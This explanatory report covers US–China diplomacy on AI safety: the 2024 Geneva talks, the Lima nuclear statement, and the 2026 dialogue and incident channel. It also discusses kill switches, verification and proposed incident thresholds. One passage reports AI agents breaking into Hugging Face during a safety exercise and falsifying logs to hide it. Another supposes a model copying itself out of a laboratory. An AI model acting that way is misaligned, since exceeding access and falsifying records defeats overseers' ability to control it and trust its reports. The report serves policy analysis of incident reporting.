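# US–China dialogue on advanced AI safety: incident channels, kill switches and limits on superintelligence

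## What is meant by superintelligence, a kill switch and verification

Nearly all the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) are based in the United States and China. In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the agreement seventh in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

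Some politicians and researchers want the two countries to go much further, and have proposed off switches for AI systems, a joint slowdown and even a ban on superintelligence. With a slowdown or a ban, each country would need a way to check that the other was complying. Most of the arguments about these proposals are hard to follow without a rough idea of how developers make AI systems.

### How developers train and run a frontier model

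A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word fragment (a "token") that might come next. Its output depends on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. The weights start out random. During training, computers run text through the function, compare its prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. In a later stage, the developer has the model attempt whole tasks, such as writing a working program, and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

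Compute is the calculation that all this takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and a common rule of thumb for the main stage of training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. An invented model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, sustains perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice, so 20,000 of them would be busy for about 87 days.

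Running the finished model takes far less compute than training it. Each token takes roughly 2N operations, so a 500-token answer takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the owner could generate some 120 billion such answers before matching the compute of the training run. At two bytes each, the weights would fill about one terabyte, or one ordinary hard drive. Training is a slow industrial project that needs a building full of chips, but it produces a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the file, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

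Few companies lead because training is so expensive. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as the major American contenders, and DeepSeek as the best-known Chinese rival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the newspaper that investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion. Chips are the other constraint. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Joe Biden, said that the heads of China's top laboratories had openly complained about having too little compute, and that some doubted they would ever catch up.

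A developer can follow a leader more cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. In April 2026 the White House's science office accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, though it did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the practice.

### Superintelligence, and what the White House calls "SI"

Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. There is general agreement that nobody has built it yet. Jowi Morales, in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), writes that today's models are "nowhere near" that level. This stronger claim is harder to assess because models already outperform specialists at some tasks while failing at others, and researchers have no agreed way to measure the remaining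 gap. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less demanding. It usually means a model that can do any intellectual task a person can, though it also has no agreed definition.

Much of the worry is about how one might lead to the other through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Whether progress would keep accelerating is an open question. It would if each generation speeds up research by more than the remaining problems get harder, but it may not if every experiment still has to wait for scarce chips. According to the Los Angeles Times, the prevailing theory in the American industry is that the first company to start this loop will leave all its competitors behind, which gives companies a reason to race. Some of the same people are also frightened of the loop because human researchers might stop understanding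 the systems in it.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It would not strictly require superintelligence. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that in 2026 nearly 700 AI agents (programs that use a model to act on their own, such as by running code) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. OpenAI, whose models powered the agents, could still shut them down, so this was a serious accident but not loss of control.

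American and Chinese officials have not worried about these things equally. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese had found American talk of loss of control "a bit abstract". Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said that China concentrates on using AI in factories and robots, while the United States concentrates on AGI. Remler thinks China is behind because it lacks chips, not by choice, and he is suspicious of its claimed lack of interest in AGI. The disagreement matters for any agreement on limits. If China has no great wish for superintelligence, it would give up little by accepting a ban. If it is merely short of chips, a ban would either keep it in second place or give it time to catch up, depending on how long the ban lasted.

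President Donald Trump has made the vocabulary much more confusing. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that Americans should stop saying "artificial intelligence" and say "super intelligence" instead, because the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*). A week later he signed an executive order to that effect, which Hindustan Times reproduces in full in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The order's third section gives "SI" exactly the meaning that federal law already gave to AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) traces that meaning to a statute that covers machine-based systems which make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set, a definition broad enough to include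 a film recommender. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to enact.

"SI" is the administration's name for all AI, whereas superintelligence does not exist yet. The White House fact sheet on the September summit, quoted in The Korea Times article *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". A reader who knows only the researchers' term would think the channel was for incidents involving superintelligence. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same sentence with "AI" in place of "SI", which plainly covers systems in use today. The White House also reported that the two leaders had agreed to adopt the new term, but the Chinese list of eight points contains no such agreement.

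The terms can also be confused in the other direction. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which sounds like a bill to prohibit AI to anyone who has picked up the White House's usage.

### Kill switches and verification

A kill switch stops a machine in an emergency, like the cord that cuts a motorboat's engine when the driver falls overboard. For AI, the term covers any means by which people can stop a running system. An operator can end the program. The company that hosts a model can close the account of a customer who misuses it, or withdraw the model from everyone. Someone can cut the power to a data centre, and engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless they receive permission to continue. Ending a program doesn't stop a second copy elsewhere, and closing accounts doesn't stop people from running a model whose weights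 have been published. Any proposal for a kill switch therefore raises the questions of which machines it would stop and who would control it. Beijing would view a switch that Washington could use on Chinese data centres very differently from one that each government kept for its own.

Verification means the methods by which one party to an agreement checks that the other is keeping it. Nuclear treaties have relied on satellites that photograph missile silos and on inspectors who visit bases and count warheads. AI agreements are harder to verify because, from the outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving millions of permitted customers, and the finished weights can be stored on a pocket-sized drive. The scale of a large training run is hard to hide, since it requires thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so proposals for verification tend to start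 there. The need for verification comes from mistrust more than from any known violation. Sheehan described Americans in the field who find it so hard to believe that China is not pursuing AGI that they wonder about a secret program "hidden in the mountains somewhere", a suspicion that no official assurance would settle. An incident channel depends less on verification, since it works whenever one government chooses to call the other, though neither could be sure of hearing about every incident.

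### Official talks, and why Washington wanted them in 2026

Officials in government talks speak for their countries and can commit them. Participants in a Track 2 dialogue are scholars and former officials who do not speak for their governments, so they can test ideas that no minister would dare to raise, but their conclusions are not binding. The same person can move from one kind of dialogue to the other. Sullivan negotiated for the United States until January 2025, but anything he agreed with a Chinese counterpart today would be a private opinion. Reports of what "the Americans and the Chinese" have agreed about AI often omit whether the participants represented their governments.

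For more than a year, the second Trump administration showed little interest in official talks. Sullivan said that he had urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue Biden's officials had begun in 2024, and that he found its attitude "far more laissez-faire". In spring 2026, Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release because of its capabilities. The Los Angeles Times reported that people across industry and government saw the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into the systems of government agencies, banks and healthcare providers. On the Sunday before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI like those the two countries have in other fields, but that its form was "yet to be determined".

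Mythos probably caused the turn, but the evidence is limited. It comes mostly from unnamed officials and from Sullivan, who has a stake in talks that he helped to start. The newspaper reported shared alarm in Beijing and Washington, but the evidence for Beijing is weaker. Remler described Chinese technologists whom the model had impressed "to the point of despair", which sounds more like dread of falling behind than fear of the model itself. Washington as a whole was not convinced either. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, saw "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on AI governance, because most of them believed that the winner of the race would take everything. Still, the administration's concern also reached domestic policy. An executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set the Treasury,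 War and Homeland Security departments a 60-day deadline for work on the secure deployment of frontier models.

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to sell China the most capable AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, on the ground that such chips could strengthen China's military. The department has revised the rules repeatedly. On 16 November 2026 it extended them to remote access, meaning the use of certain advanced chips and servers over the internet, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Beijing regards the controls as an attempt to hold back China's development, and CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* listed preventing new ones among Beijing's aims for the May summit. This objection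 also affects safety talks, because the country with fewer chips may see little difference between a ceiling on training compute and a ban on chip sales. Sullivan said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and they expect to meet again in Miami in December, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The US–China meetings that have touched on AI so far are these:

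- November 2023, Woodside, California: Biden and Xi
- May 2024, Geneva: American and Chinese officials
- November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi
- 14–15 May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi
- 23–25 September 2026, Washington: Trump and Xi
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi

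## The Geneva talks and the Lima statement of 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Sullivan later said on PBS's *Amanpour and Company* that he and his Chinese counterpart had prepared the proposal. The two governments described the talks differently from the start. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says they are meant to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists them among areas for dialogue and cooperation and does not mention risk. According to the ministry, Xi also complained at the meeting that American export controls seriously hurt China's legitimate interests.

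The two countries' top diplomats, Antony Blinken and Wang Yi, agreed in April 2024 to go ahead with a first session. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May and never held a second one.

### Who went to Geneva

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign-policy staff. Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Their team came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

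Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, writes that Washington sent technical experts to Geneva for a detailed conversation about extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame this mismatch for the discussion's drift into politics and trade.

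However, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) also lists the science ministry, the industry and information technology ministry, the internet regulator and the state economic planner in the Chinese delegation, so four of its six bodies were not diplomatic. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that these agencies attended in support, under a department that handles relations with the United States and does not usually negotiate on technical AI governance. The newsletter compares this with Beijing's approach to climate talks, which served both as a technical exchange and as a way to steady the wider relationship.

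Not everyone agrees that the Americans were the experts. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes technical expertise as "sorely lacking" in Geneva and the channel as dependent on generalists from the NSC and the diplomatic service. This is partly compatible with calling the Americans experts, since a specialist in technology policy may never have tested a model. The delegations probably differed more in what their governments had sent them to do than in how much they knew about AI.

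### How the talks turned to export controls

The day before the session, American officials set out their aims in a Reuters report, published by BusinessLIVE as *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024). They wanted to discuss the full range of risks and find out whether some rules might suit all countries. They ruled out technical collaboration, and one added that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". This kept the subject Xi had raised at Woodside off the American agenda.

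Beijing had reasons to attend anyway. Tong Zhao, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China hoped to gain insight and influence through international discussions of AI, and to look like a responsible power willing to lead.

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese delegates dismissed the Americans' worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly moved the conversation to export controls. The Chinese foreign ministry's readout, which Geopolitechs published in translation, is consistent with that account. The ministry reported that China had argued for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI and had taken "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure".

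Like the Chinese, the Americans used part of the meeting to complain about the other government. The White House reported that its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* noted that the NSC's spokeswoman did not elaborate. Geopolitechs guesses that she meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no project.

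Center blames Beijing in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), an NPR interview. He says the Chinese delegates were professional and courteous but chose "to play for geopolitical advantage". Sullivan's explanation, that Chinese officials suspected a trap, is a little kinder. Distrust might fade if the two sides kept meeting, but a government bargaining for advantage will want concessions. Singer calls the likely deal "chips for safety", meaning that Washington would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He says Washington rejected this trade in 2024 and wants it to do so again.

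Chinese commentators blamed the controls. A commentary in China Daily began its list of obstacles to cooperation on AI with the Biden administration's "small yards with high fences", Washington's own phrase for strict controls on a small set of technologies. The commentator thought they were meant to suppress China's progress. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, unnamed observers said that Washington's "obsession" with AI as a field of competition was hindering cooperation. On this view, the United States was asking China for restraint while already holding it back. Both newspapers are state-run, so they are good evidence of the official line but weaker evidence of what Yang Tao's delegation thought.

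There is little dispute that the Chinese delegates raised the chip controls, which the American side had already declared non-negotiable. The dispute is over motive, and Center himself has given Beijing some evidence for its case. He advised the negotiators of 2026 not to lose sight of the point that "the United States must lead in all facets of AI". A Chinese official who read that could fairly wonder whether an American safety proposal was also meant to protect an American lead. Sullivan's standard defence, that the controls affect only a very small fraction of trade, does little to answer that concern, because the chips in that fraction are the ones that train frontier models.

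But the controls did not prevent the Chinese delegates from discussing loss of control as well. If Center and the four attendees are right, the delegates treated it as a distraction. Beijing has since changed its position to some degree, which is the best evidence that this was a choice it could revise. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own evaluations for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described as similar to his company's.

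Geneva can also be judged too harshly. Geopolitechs wrote that it felt like a meeting for "setting up the table". In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that the meeting produced no significant results but says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed further work. Neither side's readout named those areas.

### What Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima

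Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that both countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The official Chinese summary also included the point about nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

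The two presidents signed no joint text and affirmed a need without making a legal promise, though people often call the statement an agreement, as Sullivan did that day. MacCarthy and Schonander describe it as a mutual declaration in which each side announced a policy it already thought wise for its own reasons. Neither made its restraint conditional on the other's. In their view, the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce the policy. If one country dropped it, the other could accuse it of bad faith but not of breaking a treaty.

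The wording is also narrower than some reports of it. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of the "command and control" of nuclear weapons. That term normally covers all the sensors, computers and communication links through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders. The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A military could have an AI system read the radar data, estimate whether missiles were on their way and recommend a response, and its government could still claim that a human decides, as long as a president gave the order.

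The honesty of that claim would depend on what "human control" means, which the readout does not define. A president who has a few minutes to accept or reject a machine's recommendation, and no independent way to check it, is in control only in a weak sense. The readout also does not provide for inspections, an exchange of information about nuclear systems or another meeting on the subject. Several later proposals are meant to fill these gaps.

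Sullivan made modest claims for the statement. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he told reporters in Lima that "you need to start somewhere". He did not believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he saw a longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces".

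### Why the narrow statement succeeded

The simplest explanation for the Lima statement is that it required neither government to change its behaviour, since neither planned to let a machine launch its missiles. Neither was tempted to cheat, so there was little need for verification. The statement also had no bearing on who would win the AI race. A Chinese negotiator would find nothing in it that would slow a Chinese company or preserve an American lead. A general discussion of frontier risk offered no such reassurance, since almost any resulting measure might end up limiting what China could build.

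The Lima meeting supports this. Xi objected to the export controls there too, and Biden defended them. The chip dispute was as bitter as it had been in May, but it did not block the nuclear sentence, on which the two governments had no conflict of interest. In a commentary published a week after Geneva, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned that nobody could fully separate talks on AI from the rest of the relationship. That seems right for talks on AI in general, though the nuclear sentence was an exception.

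Even so, Sullivan insists that the sentence was hard to get. He writes that it took more than a year to negotiate because Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk and because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Any agreement with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. A reporter in Lima reminded him that China had earlier refused to sign a comparable declaration in Seoul and asked what had changed. Sullivan said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and that now there was one. He ran the negotiation and is the main source on how hard it was, so he may be exaggerating, but the refusal in Seoul suggests that he is not inventing the difficulty.

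His timetable also means that work on the statement began around the time of Woodside, some six months before the delegations met in Geneva. The White House presented Lima as "building on" the AI dialogue, and the Geneva session may have helped, but it was not the statement's only source. The statement had a year of preparation and the personal attention of both presidents, more of each than Geneva had.

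It is doubtful how far this success would carry over to harder subjects. A limit on training or a shared off switch would lack the features that made the statement easy to accept. Both countries would have to give something up, and each would want proof that the other was doing the same.

### How the channel lapsed

When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the understanding, he replied, "No, obviously not." The new administration's lack of interest only partly explains why the dialogue lapsed, because it had stalled before Trump took office. Geopolitechs had reported that the two governments agreed to hold a second round, but none took place in the eight months of Biden's term that remained after Geneva. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter published after the Beijing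 summit of May 2026, describes a two-year freeze, which would have begun in the spring of 2024. With an American election only months away, Beijing may have seen little point in bargaining with officials who might soon leave office.

Asia Society's bureaucratic explanation is that the channel belonged to a few people at the NSC and the State Department, and no institution with both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them had a stake in keeping it open. Center's post as special envoy also disappeared in the transition. This explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from a lack of interest at the top. An agency that tests models might have kept up contact with its Chinese counterparts, but only if the White House had allowed it.

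The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) lists several of the White House's other priorities in 2025. The administration raised tariffs on Chinese goods and published an AI Action Plan that called for American technological dominance. It also added more Chinese companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. At the same time, it became more willing to bargain over chips and put a levy on sales to China of AI processors in the class of Nvidia's H200. Geopolitechs observes that the two governments' negotiations about AI in this period were mostly about chip controls and access to compute, which the American delegation had refused to negotiate in Geneva.

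## The dialogue and incident channel agreed in 2026

The AI talks that resumed in 2026 grew out of US–China trade negotiations rather than the diplomatic channel that had lapsed after Geneva. Trump had put his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in charge of those negotiations. By late November the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue and to open a line for warning each other about AI incidents, but they had published very little about how either would work.

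### From Beijing in May to Shenzhen in November

China announced the dialogue first. After the Beijing summit of 14–15 May, its foreign ministry said that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to set up talks between their governments. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit promised a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but Asia Society noted that Washington had issued no matching statement about an AI dialogue, and took this as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready for one.

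Bessent counted talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, according to AI Safety in China, and said they aimed to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, which include criminals and terrorists. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda, but before the summit China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". That could also cover how models behave inside the two countries' own laboratories.

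Bessent told CNBC that he did not think there would be any discussions if China were leading the race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and then roll them out to the world. Cai Cuihong, who studies AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. But she favoured exchanges on incident reporting and model-testing methods, as long as they were mutual.

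Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen to begin. In July Reuters reported that he would lead the American side at a meeting in September, and Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, predicted that delegates would start with "basic terms, like what defines a frontier AI model" (the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

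The first session took place in New York on 20 September, days before the Washington summit. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. Bessent told reporters that they had focused on trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, is about trade except for its headline and its last sentence, which mentions that the teams also discussed AI.

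China's Commerce Ministry described the New York meeting as the eighth round of trade consultations. On 24 September, its spokesman said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under that mechanism, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Beijing therefore treats the AI dialogue as part of the trade talks, and the "next" exchange that both governments later promised means the one after New York, not the one after Geneva.

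Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that their summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Each government published its own summary of the agreed terms. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

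Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between them. The incident channel was still unfinished more than six weeks after the summit. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that Bessent hoped to build it with China.

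Ifeng also reported that the American side would focus on "super intelligence" at Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders were to meet. VOA expected the next round of the dialogue during or around that meeting. Trump and Xi spoke for an hour on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The November exchange was separate, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month five days after the call.

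The two governments had confirmed the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site udn. They planned a separate session eight days after the leaders' meeting, with preparations again running through the trade mechanism. The date comes from udn's report alone, which shows that the session was planned but not that it took place.

Trade talks moved faster. The Beijing summit had also produced a Board of Trade, which first met by video on 13 November. Its agricultural working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chips, and that early results on farm trade could build trust.

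Trump and Xi's next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in December, would be their first opportunity to endorse whatever their officials produce in November, but reports previewing the meeting give no assurance of a result on AI. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so its renewal is likely to take up much of the leaders' time.

### What the American and Chinese texts say

The Chinese and American versions are worded similarly enough to suggest that the negotiators worked from a common draft. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report, quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's version and describes how the American one differs. ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) gives the White House's date for the next exchange, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese date.

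| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for "SI" incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| Vocabulary | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |

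The dates differ only slightly. A meeting in October would have fit the White House's wording but not Beijing's. A meeting on 27 November would fit Beijing's wording, and also the White House's if "by" is read generously.

The difference in vocabulary could matter more. For now "SI" is just another name for AI, so the two texts cover the same incidents. But the administration's proposal for a new definition was due on 28 November, the day after the planned session. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, Washington could argue that the channel covered fewer incidents, even though the two governments had not renegotiated it. A Chinese official would be wise to ask about this before agreeing on a threshold.

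EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither text specifies who would staff the channel, which incidents would require a warning, or what the two governments should do after one. Stephen Wu, who runs the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked AFP whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compared the channel with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He thinks one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack if the two don't share criteria for giving notice and an understanding of how to respond.

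These gaps have to be filled together, because the staff the channel needs depend on which incidents the governments report. If they report every unauthorised login, they will need technicians who exchange messages routinely. A channel only for catastrophes may be used once in several years, but a senior official has to be available to answer it at any hour.

Bessent narrowed the first question a little when he said that each government would be able to notify the other of a serious incident involving "its" models. This works for a model that runs on one company's servers, where the company can see what happened and stop it, but it works poorly for open-weight models. If criminals in a third country used a published Chinese model to attack an American bank, the Chinese developer might know nothing about it, and Beijing could reasonably deny that the model was still its own. MacCarthy and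 Schonander list the treatment of open-source models among the issues the dialogue has yet to settle.

### Why finance and trade officials lead the talks

Bessent leads the US side because Trump put him in charge of the negotiations that led to the dialogue, and because he has a long-standing interest in AI, according to Asia Society. The Treasury doesn't normally have a major role in American AI policy, and Bessent's small staff will have to coordinate with many other agencies that want to be involved.

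His great advantage is access to the president. He Lifeng, a vice-premier, is more senior than the foreign ministry department head who led the Chinese delegation in Geneva. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, argues that He Lifeng has the standing to bring together China's economic, security and technology agencies. Bishop proposes a permanent dialogue under Bessent and He Lifeng that would meet four times a year, preferably in Switzerland, with both men attending at least twice. Their seniority, he says, would help keep the discussions from getting stuck in a bureaucracy that cannot make decisions. Bishop says he drafted the plan with OpenAI's Astra model, and he doubts that it is politically possible.

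The arrangement's main drawback is a loss of expertise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, knows more about testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. Several leading American developers voluntarily let it evaluate their models, but it has no power to block a release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause the publication of its evaluations. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds one in Beijing too, where no body has clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models.

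The gap affects the incident channel. If Beijing reported that a Chinese model had copied itself out of a laboratory, Bessent could inform the president within minutes, but he would need people to judge whether the report was plausible and which American computers might be at risk. Adding CAISI to the delegation would be the obvious remedy. For later talks on weapons of mass destruction, Asia Society recommends including experts from the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, who have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks under Top Secret conditions since April 2024.

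Another weakness is that the AI dialogue depends on the trade talks going well. If the truce collapses in January, the same officials would have to keep talking calmly about AI after they had stopped bargaining over tariffs. They might manage it, but the Geneva channel ended when political attention shifted, and a tariff war would put more strain on the dialogue than that.

The trade connection also makes it harder for Washington to keep chip export controls out of the discussion, though it seems to have managed so far. In May Bessent said that decisions on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips belonged to the Commerce Department, and the September terms on AI cover risks, benefits and incidents, with no promise about chips. The United States extended its controls to remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that it would restrict sales of advanced AI chips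 to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But MacCarthy and Schonander still consider the dialogue's relationship to chip controls unsettled. He Lifeng meets the same Americans to discuss trade, so he can raise chips there if they refuse to discuss them in the AI session.

Asia Society reports that the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, because foreign adversaries might get around the model's safeguards. Chinese delegates now have grounds to complain about access to finished models as well as to the chips that train them.

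### Proposed designs for the incident channel

According to Triolo, both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A government can't warn anyone about an accident that a company hasn't disclosed. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

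He suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution in Washington, thinks the governments would instead concentrate on incidents that do serious damage to people or the economy, such as a hospital having to close because an AI system accidentally attacked its computers.

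Both thresholds have drawbacks. Triolo's would catch accidents early, when a warning is most useful, but agents now get into systems they shouldn't so often that the channel could fill with minor reports. Officials who receive a warning every week may be slow to read the one that matters. Chan's would produce fewer reports, but by the time a hospital has shut down, officials in that country already know that something is wrong, and a warning could add only the cause and perhaps a way to stop it.

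Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If an incident of either kind affected the command of nuclear weapons, or infrastructure of similar importance, she wants the communication to reach both countries' leaders quickly. The distinction is useful because a government responsible for an accident has a strong reason to explain that it meant no harm, while one that launched an attack will probably say nothing or lie. For deliberate attacks, the channel would therefore be useful mostly when neither government controls the attackers, such as the non-state actors that Bessent worries about.

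On the Chinese side, Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a leading foreign-policy think tank, proposes shared terms for AI risks and graded responses to incidents. With graded responses, the two governments would not have to choose between Triolo's threshold and Chan's. For example, technicians could exchange short notices about a minor intrusion within a few days, while reports of damage to a hospital would go to senior officials within hours and reports of a threat to nuclear command would go straight to the presidents. The two sides would have to agree on terms first, because the grades would not work if they rated the same incident differently.

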